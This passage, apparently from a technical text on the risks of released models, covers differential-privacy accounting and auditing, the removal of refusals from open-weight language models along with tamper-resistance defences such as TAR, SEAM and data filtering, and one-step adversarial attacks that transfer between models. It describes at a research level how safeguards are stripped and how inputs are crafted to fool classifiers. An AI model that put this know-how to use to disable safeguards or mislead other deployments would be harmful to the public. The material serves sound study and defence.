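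Training normally and then adding noise to the finished parameters would be simpler, but it would ruin the model. Abadi and colleagues explain that nobody generally has a tight estimate of how much one record can affect those parameters, so the publisher would have to add enough noise for the worst case.

The strength of the guarantee that can be proved depends as much on how the privacy loss is totalled as on the noise. Nasr, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Adversary Instantiation*, note that adding up the ε of every step gives a total far above 10,000 for an accurate neural network, which guarantees nothing. Abadi and colleagues developed a more precise way to track the total. For 10,000 steps with the settings above and a δ of 1 in 100,000, their method gives an ε of about 1.26, while the best earlier theorem gives 9.34. With the same training and noise, the cap on an adversary's confidence,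 starting from even odds, therefore falls from 99.99% to 78%. Under this method ε grows roughly with the square root of the number of steps, so training four times as long roughly doubles it.

The guarantee holds even if a recipient knows C, σ, the learning rate and all the code. The hospital has to keep secret only the random noise and the random choice of records for each batch. These serve as a secret key, which most released models don't have.

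The noise can greatly reduce a model's accuracy. In *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD*, Modi, Balaji and colleagues (2026) cite figures from 2022 for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. The best accuracy was 60% with an ε of about 1, and accuracy above 80% required an ε of about 8, whereas models trained without noise exceed 99%.

### Recipients who pool their copies

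Clinics that pool identical copies of a model learn no more about the training records than one clinic could alone, because the post-processing guarantee also covers copying. Different versions trained on the same records reveal more than a single version does, and ε limits how much.

Suppose the hospital trains a classifier with ε = 1 in January and sends it to one clinic. In July it trains another on the same patients, with ε = 1 and fresh noise, and sends it to a second clinic. The probability of producing this particular pair of classifiers is the product of two probabilities. The applicant's record can change each probability by a factor of at most e, so it can change the product by a factor of at most e². If the clinics pool their classifiers, the combined guarantee therefore has ε = 2, and any δs also add up.

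| What the clinics hold together | Total ε | Cap from even odds |
|---|---|---|
| The January version | 1 | 73% |
| Two copies of the January version | 1 | 73% |
| The January and July versions | 2 | 88% |
| Twelve monthly versions | 12 | 99.999% |

To keep the total at 1, the hospital would have to train each version with ε = 0.5, which requires more noise. A patient whose record was only in the July data is exposed only through the July version, so his cap stays at 73%. For a long series of releases, the hospital can get a tighter bound than simple addition gives by carrying the accountant's running total from one training run to the next.

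By the same reasoning, the hospital can put a different fingerprint in each clinic's copy without changing ε, as long as it trains one model and adds the fingerprints afterwards without using the patient records. The fingerprinted copies are then all post-processing of that one model. If the hospital instead trained a separate model for each of the thousand clinics, their ε values would add up.

### Audits with weaker adversaries

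Privacy accounting gives a proven upper limit on leakage, and an auditor looks for a lower limit by attacking the training procedure. The auditor trains many models with a certain record and many without it, then counts how often an attack classifies the record as present in each group. These two frequencies are the attack's true positive rate (TPR) and false positive rate (FPR). With δ = 0, the definition of differential privacy requires TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR, so ε must be at least ln(TPR/FPR).

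In one 2021 test by Nasr and colleagues, on CIFAR-10 models with a proved ε of 4, the attack had a true positive rate of 1.7% and a false positive rate of 0.2%. These rates alone would imply an ε of at least 2.1. But they come from a handful of detections in 1,000 trials, and after allowing for chance, the auditors could claim a lower bound of only 0.31. With 1,000 trials, even a perfect attack could not have shown an ε above 5.60.

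The 2021 study compared six adversaries. Its paper gives these examples of the results:

| What the adversary sees | What it can plant in the training | Measured ε | Proved ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| The final model's outputs | Nothing | 0.31 (CIFAR-10) | 4 |
| The final model | One malicious record | Slightly lower than with every intermediate model | – |
| Every intermediate model | One malicious record | 0.25 (shopping records) | 2 |
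| Every intermediate model | A malicious record that changes during training | 0.37 (shopping records) | 2 |
| Every intermediate model | A malicious gradient | 0.3 | 1 |
| Every intermediate model | A malicious gradient, and all the other data | 3.6 | 4 |

On handwritten digits with a proved ε of 2, the weakest adversary did hardly better than guessing, while the strongest reached a measured ε very close to 2. To do this, the strongest adversary needed an unrealistic training run. It chose data that the starting model already classified perfectly and set the learning rate to zero, so that only noise could obscure the planted gradient. The result still means that nobody can prove a much smaller ε for this method without assuming a weaker adversary.

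Two years later, Nasr, Hayes and colleagues obtained similar results with ordinary data in *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2023). Their adversary saw every update and could insert gradients. On CIFAR-10 with a proved ε of 8, one of their statistical methods gave a measured ε of 7.09. When the adversary could only plant one record and query the finished model, the measured ε was about 1.6, and it was lower on other data and architectures.

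Audits can also catch programming errors. The 2023 study tested a faulty program that clipped the average gradient instead of each record's gradient. Its stated ε was 1.27, but the audit showed that the true value was above 35. In another faulty program, the random seed had only 100 possible values, few enough for an adversary to try them all. A similar mistake, reusing a seed, had appeared in the official example of private training for JAX, a popular software library. The auditors also found that clipping without noise gives no meaningful protection, since they measured an ε between 23 and 41 with a test that could show at most 44.

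### A recipient who sees only the final model

The standard proof treats every intermediate set of parameters as published, because it adds up the privacy loss from each training step. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Efficient, End-to-End, and Tight DP Auditing* (2025) notes that an adversary normally sees only the final model. The main exception is federated learning, in which many parties train a model together by exchanging updates. A clinic that receives only the hospital's finished classifier has less information than the proof assumes.

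Auditors often call an adversary who sees only the final model "black-box", even if that adversary has all its parameters. In *Beyond Membership* (2025), for example, a "white-box" adversary is one who sees the intermediate models.

For simple models, the hospital can take advantage of the difference. The 2021 study mentions a direct analysis of the final model that gives a much stronger guarantee when the loss is convex, or shaped like a single bowl. Logistic regression has a convex loss, so the analysis applies to the toy classifier. The study reports no known equivalent for deep neural networks.

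*Nearly Tight Black-Box Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* (Annamalai and De Cristofaro, 2024) gives reason to doubt that hiding the intermediate models protects people in practice as well as the low measurements for those networks suggested it might. The proof holds for any starting parameters, so Annamalai and De Cristofaro started from a model already trained on similar data. Ordinary records produced very small gradients in that model, which made the target record's gradient stand out. With a proved ε of 10, the measured ε rose from 3.41 to 6.48 on handwritten digits and from 0.69 to 4.96 on CIFAR-10.

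This may matter to a hospital that fine-tunes a public model, since whoever made that model chose the starting parameters. When Annamalai and De Cristofaro trained only the last layer of an existing network, they measured 8.30 if they chose bad starting parameters for that layer and 7.69 if they did not.

Some of these figures are too high. An attack needs a threshold for deciding that a record was in the data, and many auditors tried several thresholds and reported the largest ε they obtained. *Reliable Estimation of Differential Privacy under Selection Bias* (Dorseuil, Annamalai and colleagues, 2026) shows that this makes the claimed confidence too high. In simulations, lower limits on ε that should have been too high at most 5% of the time were too high up to 19.4% of the time. Dorseuil and colleagues repeated earlier audits with valid statistics, including one by Cebere and colleagues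 in which the adversary saw only the starting and final parameters but could insert gradients.

| Audit | Adversary sees | Proved ε | Measured ε, original method | Measured ε, best valid method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nasr and colleagues (2023) | Every update | 1 | 0.54 | 0.04 |
| | | 4 | 3.11 | 1.84 |
| | | 8 | 6.83 | 5.38 |
| Annamalai and De Cristofaro, last layer | Final model | 1 | 0.63 | 0.16 |
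| | | 4 | 3.47 | 2.74 |
| | | 10 | 9.14 | 8.06 |
| Cebere and colleagues | Final model | 1 | 0.72 | 0.49 |
| | | 4 | 3.31 | 3.01 |
| | | 8 | 7.11 | 6.60 |

The drop is partly due to the valid methods being conservative, so the true leakage may lie between the last two columns or above both. At large values of ε, the final-model audits still come fairly close to the proved limit after the correction. A hospital that accepts an ε of 8 or 10 in the hope that the real figure is near 1 is therefore taking a risk, especially if it trains only the last layer of somebody else's model. The audits provide much less evidence about small values of ε.

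Modi and colleagues added a filter that drops unusual records during training, to reduce the leakage that audits can find. It scores each record using only that record and the privately trained model, so the proved ε stays the same. In some tests, existing audits then found almost no leakage, and the loss of accuracy was negligible. Modi and colleagues accept that this may mean either that the filter protects people or that auditors need better attacks. Auditors usually plant unusual records, which are the kind the filter removes. The filter might also drop the record of a real patient with very unusual measurements, and the classifier would then learn less about similar patients. Modi and colleagues found this effect mild when minority groups were large enough or the filter removed few records.

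### VaultGemma

Google released a language model trained this way from the start, VaultGemma, with one billion parameters that anyone can download. Its technical report, *VaultGemma* (2025), gives an ε of at most 2 and a δ of at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. Leaving δ aside, an ε of 2 limits an adversary who starts at even odds to at most 88% confidence.

That cap applies to one sequence of 1,024 tokens, not to a person or a document. Google's team split long documents into several sequences and packed short ones together. They also sampled some documents up to seven times, and the guarantee counts each repeated sequence separately. If a sequence occurs seven times, the simplest bound covering all its copies is an ε of 14, which is practically no guarantee. A letter that appears on one web page is much better protected than one copied on a hundred sites.

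The δ is also less conservative than it looks. The training data contained 13 trillion tokens, or roughly 13 billion sequences, so δ is about one divided by the number of sequences, and Abadi and colleagues would prefer it to be smaller. A δ of this size is less worrying here than in the example of the hospital that publishes whole records, because noisy gradient descent doesn't fail by printing a random record.

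The team tested whether VaultGemma had memorised its training text. They prompted it with 50 tokens from each of about a million training samples and checked whether it produced the next 50, either exactly or with up to 10% edits. They detected no memorisation in VaultGemma but found some in every earlier Gemma model they compared. The test covers only one way of extracting text, but its result is consistent with the guarantee.

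VaultGemma is clearly weaker than Gemma 3 1B, a Google model of similar size trained without noise. The team compares it to GPT-2, which was then about five years old.

| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy science questions (ARC-E) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| Choosing a sensible continuation (HellaSwag) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

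*The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) scored the factual accuracy of text that the three models wrote. On science topics, VaultGemma averaged 39.5%, Gemma 3 50.4% and GPT-2 39.1%. On AI topics, VaultGemma scored 43.2%, well above GPT-2's 27.7% but below Gemma 3's 51.9%. Noise may not explain the whole gap with Gemma 3, because VaultGemma used the older architecture and training recipe of Gemma 2.

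A publisher can also train a model normally on public text and add noise only while fine-tuning it on private data. The VaultGemma team warns that this leaves the original training text unprotected, so calling such a model "private" may mislead people. This approach may still be a sensible compromise for a hospital that has promised privacy only to its own patients.

### What ε leaves out

The guarantee covers one record at a time. If a patient visited five times and the hospital kept five records, their combined limit is 5ε. With ε = 1, the cap on an adversary's confidence, starting from even odds, rises to 99.3%. The hospital can avoid this by merging each patient's visits into one record before training, or by clipping each patient's total contribution.

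The guarantee doesn't protect patterns across many records, which a useful model has to learn. If nearly all patients with a high first measurement carry the resistant strain, a clinic that knows the applicant's measurements can use the classifier to infer his strain, and could do so even if the hospital had left his record out. The classifier may also reveal that tuberculosis patients from one village tend to have the resistant strain, which could harm everyone who lives there.

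The value of ε also doesn't limit what people do with the model. Fine-tuning VaultGemma to write fraudulent emails doesn't weaken the guarantee for its original training data, but the guarantee doesn't protect the people who receive the emails. It also doesn't stop a clinic from selling the hospital's classifier under the clinic's name. If a clinic fine-tunes its copy on its own patients' data and shares the result, the hospital's patients keep their protection, but the clinic's patients have none unless the clinic adds noise too.

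## Removing safeguards from a downloaded model

Differential privacy protects the people in a model's training data, but a general-purpose language model can also harm people outside it. Publishers therefore train such models to refuse some requests, such as those for help with fraud or weapons. A recipient who wants that help is an adversary with a different goal from the clinic's and targets the public.

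### Refusals on a server and in a download

A language model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, when it learns to predict a huge quantity of text. The publisher then fine-tunes it on examples of refusing harmful requests. If the model runs on the publisher's server, the publisher can also filter questions and answers with separate programs, close accounts, and retrain the model when somebody finds a wording that gets past the refusals. *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, an NPR report reprinted by WXXI News, mentions that people have done this by disguising requests as poems.

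A recipient who downloads the model faces only its refusals, which are stored in parameters that the recipient controls. The publisher can ship its filters with the model, but *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes them as trivial to disable. The UK AI Security Institute agrees in *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, but says that filters can still prevent accidents and stop unsophisticated users, and that developers can build them into their own products.

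Refusals are easy to remove because refusal training changes so little. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) quote earlier research which found that fine-tuning usually puts a thin "wrapper" around a model's abilities and leaves them intact. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) note that people who fine-tune a model for harmful purposes are often just removing its refusals, not teaching it anything new. Similarly, editing b in the toy classifier changed its answers but not what it had learned about the two measurements.

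Recipients can also weaken a model's refusals by accident. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) found that fine-tuning on harmless data made models more willing to answer harmful requests, with little loss of ability. A clinic that fine-tunes a downloaded language model to write discharge letters might weaken its refusals without noticing.

### Altered models in circulation

In May 2026, the Financial Times and Alice, a company that tests AI models for safety, examined how easily people can deliberately remove a model's refusals. The Financial Times used a freely available tool to strip them from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes, without specialist hardware, according to *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*, The Irish Times' reprint of the Financial Times report. The altered model answered questions that the original had refused, including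 one about the lethal dose of a poison. An altered version of Google's Gemma 3 wrote code for stealing credit-card details. Google said that all open models face this problem, and Meta declined to comment.

The test showed that the altered models no longer refused, but it is weaker evidence that they were dangerous. Reference books already list the lethal doses of well-known poisons, and the newspaper did not report whether the models' answers were correct.

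The tool's author, Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, told the Financial Times that people had used it to make over 3,500 altered models, which had been downloaded 13 million times. He also said he had removed the safeguards from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release. All these figures come from Weidmann, and even an accurate download count could overstate the number of people who downloaded the models, since one person may download many models or the same model many times.

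The figures from Hugging Face are easier to check because the platform lists its models publicly. WXXI News reports that Hugging Face listed more than 6,000 models whose safeguards people had removed using one method, up from about 600 in 2024. Researchers at NCITE, a US counterterrorism research centre, found that these outnumber the models whose safeguards people removed in other ways.

Nobody knows how many people use altered models to cause harm, because the models run on their users' own computers. Most of the evidence is anecdotal. Someone in a chat room for Islamic State supporters claimed to have used an "uncensored" model to research an attack, and a user of a cybercrime forum recommended the tool to someone planning scam calls. The evidence is stronger for image models. Casper and colleagues report that altered open models have become the most common means of producing synthetic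 images of child sexual abuse. Altered language models also have legitimate uses. Alice's chief executive mentions cybersecurity research, and police may use them to simulate terrorist attacks.

### Resistance as a claim about a budget

Some publishers and researchers try to make models whose safeguards survive tampering, meaning changes to the model's parameters or internal states. Casper and colleagues argue that anyone can undo any safeguard with enough fine-tuning on enough data. A claim that a model resists tampering is therefore meaningful only with a stated limit on how much fine-tuning and data the attacker can use.

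Let B be the attacker's budget, which covers training steps, training data and computing power. Let H be how harmful the model's answers are after the attack, and U how capable the model still is. A complete claim names a budget B, a tolerable level of harm h and a minimum level of capability u, and says that

for every attack that costs at most B, either H ≤ h or U < u

A claim that an attack removes a model's safeguards should also cover the model's remaining capability, because a model that agrees to everything but can't write a coherent sentence isn't much use to a criminal. When Hossain and colleagues used an attack to make Qwen3-8B as harmful as possible, the model's accuracy on a general-knowledge test fell from 59% to 18%. They therefore counted only attacks that reduced a model's accuracy by at most a tenth of its original value.

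Several groups measure harmfulness with StrongREJECT, an automatic judge that scores answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1. It gives higher scores to answers that comply and are specific and convincing, so a high score doesn't prove that the instructions would work.

Researchers who propose a defence often claim that it withstands thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training examples. According to a review by Casper and colleagues, even the best defences withstood only several hundred training steps when other researchers attacked them. The gap may be smaller than it looks, because one step usually processes several examples. At eight examples per step, 400 steps would use 3,200 examples. However, Hossain and colleagues, citing an earlier version of that review, give the claims in steps too, which would make the gap as large as it first appears.

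### Training a model to resist fine-tuning

One way to build a resistant model is to attack it during training. In a method called TAR, the publisher repeatedly simulates a short harmful fine-tuning run and measures how harmful the model is afterwards. It then adjusts the parameters from before the simulated attack so that the same attack would achieve less. If θ stands for those parameters and attack(θ) for the parameters after the attack, TAR minimises

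average harm of attack(θ) + λ × (loss of θ on ordinary tasks)

where the average runs over the simulated attacks and λ sets how much the publisher cares about keeping the model useful.

SEAM, another method, makes harmful fine-tuning ruin the model. It arranges the parameters so that the gradients for harmful answers and ordinary tasks point in opposite directions, which means that a training step that improves the model's harmful answers also degrades its performance on ordinary tasks.

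In unlearning, the publisher trains a finished model to lose its knowledge of a chosen subject, rather than to refuse requests about it. In a version called circuit breaking, the publisher trains the model so that its internal states no longer resemble the original ones when it reads harmful text, but stay the same when it reads harmless text. *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) describes a newer form that tries to prevent a released model from learning the forbidden subject from new data.

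These methods all have to anticipate what an attacker will do. Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, surveyed fifteen recent defences and found that each relied on assumptions about the attacker's limits, such as that the attacker would change the parameters only slightly or train only briefly. An attacker who has the weights doesn't have to stay within those limits.

### What happens when the attacker keeps going

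Zloczower and colleagues tested what happens when the attacker keeps fine-tuning. They applied six of the defences to four open models and fine-tuned each defended model on the same 9,000 harmful examples for three passes, or 3,375 steps. They ran the attack at three learning rates, which made 72 runs on defended models, and measured harmfulness and capability during training.

Harmfulness was higher at the end than at the start in all 72 runs. The average increase was 0.372, though the smallest was only 0.022. On Llama 3.1, at the highest learning rate, the six defended models finished between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended model finished at 0.528. In most runs, harmfulness rose during the first pass through the data, after about as much training as the undefended model needed, so many of the defences did little even to delay the increase.

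Results varied a good deal by model and defence, as these examples from the highest learning rate show. Capability is the average accuracy on four standard tests.

| Defence and model | Harmfulness | Capability, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccine on Llama 2 | Rose from 0.013 to 0.393 | 0.451 → 0.537 |
| CTRAP on Zephyr | Rose from 0.028 to 0.521 | 0.574 → 0.501 |
| VAA on Qwen3 | Peaked at 0.363, ended at 0.241 | 0.455 → 0.255 |
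| VAA on Zephyr | Never above 0.069 | 0.425 → 0.378 |

On Qwen3, VAA arguably worked. Most of the test questions offer four answers, so a model with an accuracy of 0.255 is probably doing little better than guessing, and the attacker is left with a mildly harmful model that has almost no capability. On Zephyr, VAA kept harmfulness low throughout, but it had already reduced the model's capability before the attack, from 0.664 in the undefended version. Zloczower and colleagues don't know whether the defence would hold beyond three passes. They also ran each combination only once, with one set of harmful examples.

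Hossain and colleagues tested 21 open models, five of which had special defences, against nine kinds of tampering, including fine-tuning on harmful data, fine-tuning on harmless data, and altering the model's internal states. They tried 40 settings for each pair of model and attack, about 7,500 attempts in all, and kept the most harmful result in which the model lost no more than a tenth of its accuracy. For every model, at least one attack raised harmfulness above 0.74.

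Of the five specially defended models, the one trained with TAR did best. Its worst score was 0.12 lower than that of the same model without the defence. But even before any attack, its accuracy on general knowledge was about 18%, compared with 45% for the undefended model. Most of that drop came from wrong answers, though some came from answers in the wrong format. Few people would choose to download such a model, and anyone who wanted one for harmful purposes could download the undefended version instead.

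The same study shows how much a defence's apparent strength depends on the attack used to test it. Hossain and colleagues also ran a weak attack, limited to 64 steps on data of which only 2% was harmful. Booster, a defence they tuned against this attack, cut the harmfulness of the attacked Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the full attack, no version of either defence they tuned kept harmfulness below 0.82. Booster might therefore help a company that offers fine-tuning and screens its clients' data, because a client may get only a few harmful examples past the screening, whereas someone who has downloaded the model can train it on harmful examples alone.

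Most of the models had at most 8 billion parameters, but larger ones seem no safer. In a preliminary test with only 64 harmful examples, a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters reached 0.93.

Conclusions in this field can change quickly. In the February 2026 abstract of their study, Hossain and colleagues named Triplet as a leading defence. In the later version, for a conference in August, they dropped that claim and said that current defences largely fail.

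### Tampering without training

A recipient can also remove a model's safeguards without fine-tuning it. Defences meant to stop a model from learning harmful behaviour may not help if the model already contains the relevant knowledge and only refuses to output it.

*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* reports a test of three open models against tampering that requires no training and need not change any weights. The attackers manipulated either the model's input text or its internal states as it ran. One model had a safeguard meant to ruin it if someone fine-tuned it for harm, and another came from a publisher that had tried to build in safety during pretraining. Both kinds of manipulation substantially increased the share of harmful answers.

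Kuo and colleagues tested TAR and SEAM against two attacks that take little compute. One edits the parameters directly, without any training, and the other changes only the text. The direct edit was more effective. For each of three standard sets of harmful requests, the table gives the share that an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 answered before and after that edit.

| Set of requests | No special defence | SEAM | TAR |
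|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 13% → 85% | 2% → 73% | 5% → 26% |
| AdvBench | 5% → 97% | 0% → 96% | 4% → 62% |
| HarmBench | 7% → 97% | 1% → 93% | 29% → 33% |

SEAM provided hardly any protection because an edit without training never triggers its trap, which might well have ruined the model if the attacker had fine-tuned it. TAR held up better, but its results are less certain than they look because the same paper gives its HarmBench figure as 33% in one table and 77% in another.

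These figures also favor the attacker, because Kuo and colleagues made up to 96 differently edited versions of each model and counted a request as answered if any version answered it. With ten versions chosen in advance, the attack still achieved 85% of its full success on average. For this model, changing only the text raised SEAM's figures modestly, to between 6% and 10%. The claim that safeguards fail even when the weights stay the same therefore rests mainly on *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*.

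Kuo and colleagues then added the direct edit to the attacks simulated in training, which lowered the success of both attacks by 10% to 20%. However many attacks publishers simulate, attackers can invent others, and none of these safeguards comes with a proof like that of differential privacy.

### Leaving the knowledge out

Removing a model's refusals won't reveal something it never learned. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with biology that could be relevant to biological weapons. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text, filtering the text for some models but not others.

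The filter first searches each document for keywords from a list. Over 90% of documents contain fewer than two of these keywords and are kept. The stricter version of the filter, which uses less computing power, removes all the others. The more precise version uses a small language model to classify the others and removes only some of them. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

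Ignorance was hard to measure because a model could beat chance on the standard test without knowing the material. Each question has four answers, so guessing should score 25%, but always picking the longest answer scored 46%. O'Brien and colleagues removed questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone. They also used a second test, in which the model rates each answer without seeing the alternatives.

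On this second test, the filtered models did no better than chance, with no apparent loss of general ability. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on up to 300 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed, over about 10,000 steps. According to the study, the filtered models were more than ten times as resistant to this as models protected by circuit breaking. Fine-tuning on harmless encyclopedia text also quickly undid circuit breaking, but it did not restore the knowledge missing from the filtered models. The UK AI Security Institute regards filtering as one of the two most important techniques for open models, but its staff took part in the study, so it is not an independent judge.

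When O'Brien and colleagues gave the filtered models a passage containing the answer, the models used it without difficulty. Circuit breaking helped against this, and combining it with filtering worked better than either alone, but no combination withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text. The researchers point out that someone who can find the right passage could also read it without the model, so the extra danger may be small. That argument is stronger for a single fact than for a long project in which the model would have to find and connect many documents.

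Filtering training data also seems to work only for some kinds of harm. It can keep specialised scientific knowledge, which comes from a small share of documents, out of a model. Models trained on data without toxic text haven't been consistently harder to misuse, perhaps because being rude or agreeing to a harmful request takes no special knowledge. Kawin Ethayarajh of the University of Chicago told the Financial Times that such a model may even be too naive to notice malicious requests. Casper and colleagues say filtering may not suit fields such as cybersecurity, where attackers and defenders need similar knowledge. They report that filtering was ineffective for gpt-oss, an open model that OpenAI had studied under worst-case fine-tuning, so the details of the filter probably matter.

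O'Brien and colleagues also tried mixing false information about dangerous biology into the training data, hoping to make the models even harder to teach. The false information gave no clear benefit over filtering and often raised the models' scores on the test.

The models trained on filtered data were small, were not trained as chatbots, and were weaker than other open models of the same size. Nobody knows yet whether a much larger model could work out the missing knowledge from the data that remains.

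### How much 10,000 steps cost

The longest attack in *Deep Ignorance* took about 17 hours on two high-end graphics processors. At a rental price of $3 an hour per processor, it would cost about $100. O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 training steps is not many in absolute terms, and that anyone able to run 100 steps can almost certainly run thousands.

They think the data may be the real obstacle. The biology texts they used for the attack are a fairly harmless substitute for truly dangerous material, and came from a project that spent over $200,000 on its datasets and tests. Collecting the dangerous material would require experts and could cost tens of thousands of dollars. But other AI models may make this cheaper. *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* cites research suggesting that attackers can bring out harmful abilities in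 one model by training it on a safeguarded model's answers.

An adversary needs little data to remove a model's ordinary refusals. The UK AI Security Institute says that a few dozen examples and a few minutes are enough to undo current fine-tuned defences.

### Whether a breakable safeguard is worth having

Safeguards can be worth building even if a determined recipient can remove any of them, because harm to the public adds up across recipients. A safeguard that stops nine out of ten would-be fraudsters prevents a lot of fraud.

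Some evidence suggests that the difficulty of removing safeguards deters people. As removal tools became easier to use, the number of Hugging Face models altered by the most common method grew about tenfold. Open models also became better and more popular over the same period, so ease of use explains only part of the growth. The count includes only altered models that people share, and it doesn't measure how many people use them to do harm.

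Once one person removes a model's safeguards and posts the altered copy online, others can use it without removing the safeguards themselves. Suppose that 10,000 people want to misuse a model, but only 100 of them can remove its safeguards. If each of those 100 independently has a 5% chance of posting an altered copy, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or more than 99%. The other 9,900 then need no skill beyond downloading a file. Making removal take ten days instead of ten minutes therefore does little to stop people who are willing to search for an altered copy.

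Refusals still stop people who act on impulse or don't know that altered copies exist. Hosting platforms can make these copies harder to get by taking them down, though Weidmann told NPR that he is working to keep his tool accessible if they do.

Filtering is more likely to deter the first attacker, who needs rare data and expertise as well as a computer. Fewer people will attempt that, and a state laboratory that succeeded might keep the result to itself. But if one of them publishes a copy with the knowledge restored, anyone who downloads it can get around the filter. Filtering also achieves little if another publisher has already released an equally capable unfiltered model.

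A publisher deciding whether to release a language model should assume that anyone who wants a version without refusals will have one, probably within days. The publisher can count training-data filtering as a safeguard, but only for as long as it expects the missing knowledge to be hard to restore.

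## Recipients who attack other users of the same model

A recipient can harm people who use the same model elsewhere. They can search their copy for inputs that it gets wrong and feed those inputs to another deployment, or they can alter their copy and persuade other people to install it. Removing the model's refusals, by contrast, changes only the recipient's own copy.

### Finding an error on one's own copy

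Suppose an employee of one partner clinic wants another clinic to overlook a patient's resistant strain, and both clinics run the toy classifier. Training moves the parameters so that the loss falls. The employee instead computes the slope of the loss with respect to each measurement and moves the measurements so that the loss rises. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, give the simplest version of this attack, which takes a single step:

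x′ = x + a × sign(∇ₓ loss)

Here ∇ₓ loss is the list of slopes, "sign" replaces each slope with +1 or −1, and a is the most any one input may change. Researchers usually write a as ε, which is unrelated to the ε of differential privacy.

For the patient with measurements 2 and 1, who has the resistant strain, the classifier gives p = 0.62, and the slopes are −0.19 and 0.11. With a = 0.7, the first measurement drops to 1.3 and the second rises to 1.7. This lowers p to 0.49, so the classifier now labels the strain "ordinary".

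These changes are large because the toy classifier has only two inputs. The attack shifts z by a multiplied by the sum of the weights' absolute values, which is 0.8 here. If a linear classifier of X-rays had 10,000 pixels and weights with absolute values of about 0.01, that sum would be about 100. Changing every pixel by 0.01 would then shift z by about 1, enough to take p from 0.62 to 0.38. A doctor would probably not notice the change to the image if pixel values run from 0 to 1.

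The employee still has to get the altered measurements into the other clinic's classifier. With laboratory results, that would probably take a break-in. The attack is much easier on a system that takes inputs from strangers, such as a spam filter or a service that checks uploaded photographs.

### Why the same change fools other models

If the other clinic runs an identical copy, that copy will make the same mistake. The attack may also work if the clinic has fine-tuned its copy, or even if it uses a classifier that another hospital trained on different patients. The table gives p for the same patient under three classifiers. The employee worked out the changes using only the first.

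| Classifier | w₁, w₂, b | p before | p with a = 0.7 | p with a = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The employee's copy | 0.5, −0.3, −0.2 | 0.62 | 0.49 | 0.41 |
| A fine-tuned copy | 0.55, −0.35, −0.2 | 0.63 | 0.48 | 0.39 |
| Another hospital's classifier | 0.8, −0.1, −0.6 | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.48 |

The one-step attack on a linear classifier depends only on the signs of the weights. If a high first measurement is associated with resistance, both hospitals' classifiers will have a positive w₁, and the same change will shift both classifiers' scores in the wrong direction. The size of the shift depends on weights the employee can't see, so an attacker who can't test the result would choose a larger change to be safe.

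In a deep network, the slopes also depend on the features its hidden layers compute. A fine-tuned descendant usually keeps many of its parent's features, while a network trained separately may have learned different ones. Attacks can still carry over between unrelated networks. *Almost for Free* (2026) describes image filters tuned to fool one model that also fooled two others with different architectures. One filter succeeded almost three times as often on another model as on the one it was tuned for.

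Tramèr and colleagues distinguish two attackers who lack the target's parameters. An interactive black-box attacker can query the target and adapt to its answers, while a non-interactive one must develop the attack entirely on a local model, without any answers from the target. Both know the architecture and training procedure. Someone who attacks a fine-tuned descendant of a released model may be non-interactive, but they also have the parameters from which the target was fine-tuned, which the definition doesn't include.

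### When a borrowed attack beats a direct one

A common defence, adversarial training, adds altered inputs with their correct labels to the training data. Tramèr and colleagues examined two image classifiers trained this way on inputs altered by one-step attacks. The first misclassified 22% of unaltered photographs. A one-step attack using the classifier's own gradients raised its error rate only to 26.6%, but a one-step attack computed on an undefended model and transferred to the classifier raised it to 36.3%. The second classifier's error rate was 21.4% under the direct attack and 31.0% under the transferred one.

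The defence made the models' gradients misleading. The loss curved so sharply around each photograph that the gradient there poorly predicted the loss a short distance away. An undefended model's gradients did not have this problem, and attacks that followed them often worked on the defended model too.

The rule that a copy is at least as useful to an attacker as queries still holds, because it concerns the best attacks possible with each. When Tramèr and colleagues took a small random step before computing the gradient, the direct attack caused errors on 64.8% of photographs for the first model and 37.5% for the second. A developer who tests only the simplest white-box attack could badly overestimate a model's safety.

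They then trained new models on inputs that fooled other, fixed models. For the second architecture, the error rate under the worst transferred attack fell from 34.5% to 27.0%. The stronger direct attacks still worked about as well as before. This defence might help a publisher that keeps its parameters on a server, but a recipient of the model could use the direct attack.

### Attacks that start from a shared pre-trained model

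Many organisations now build their models on the same few public ones. *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability* (Arakelyan, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2025) uses 352 image classifiers, trained from 21 public models, to test about 20,000 pairs in which one classifier is used to attack another with the same parent. The attacks worked well when the target's owner had trained only new final layers, but much less well when the owner had fine-tuned all the parameters.

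Arakelyan and colleagues also tried an attack that uses only the public parent. It alters an image to make the parent's internal description of it as different as possible from that of the original, without knowing what the target classifies. On average, this was nearly as successful as a white-box attack on the target, however the owner had fine-tuned the model. It also beat an attack that queries the target, but that comparison means little because the query attack was limited to 10 queries per image, and such attacks normally need between 1,000 and 100,000.

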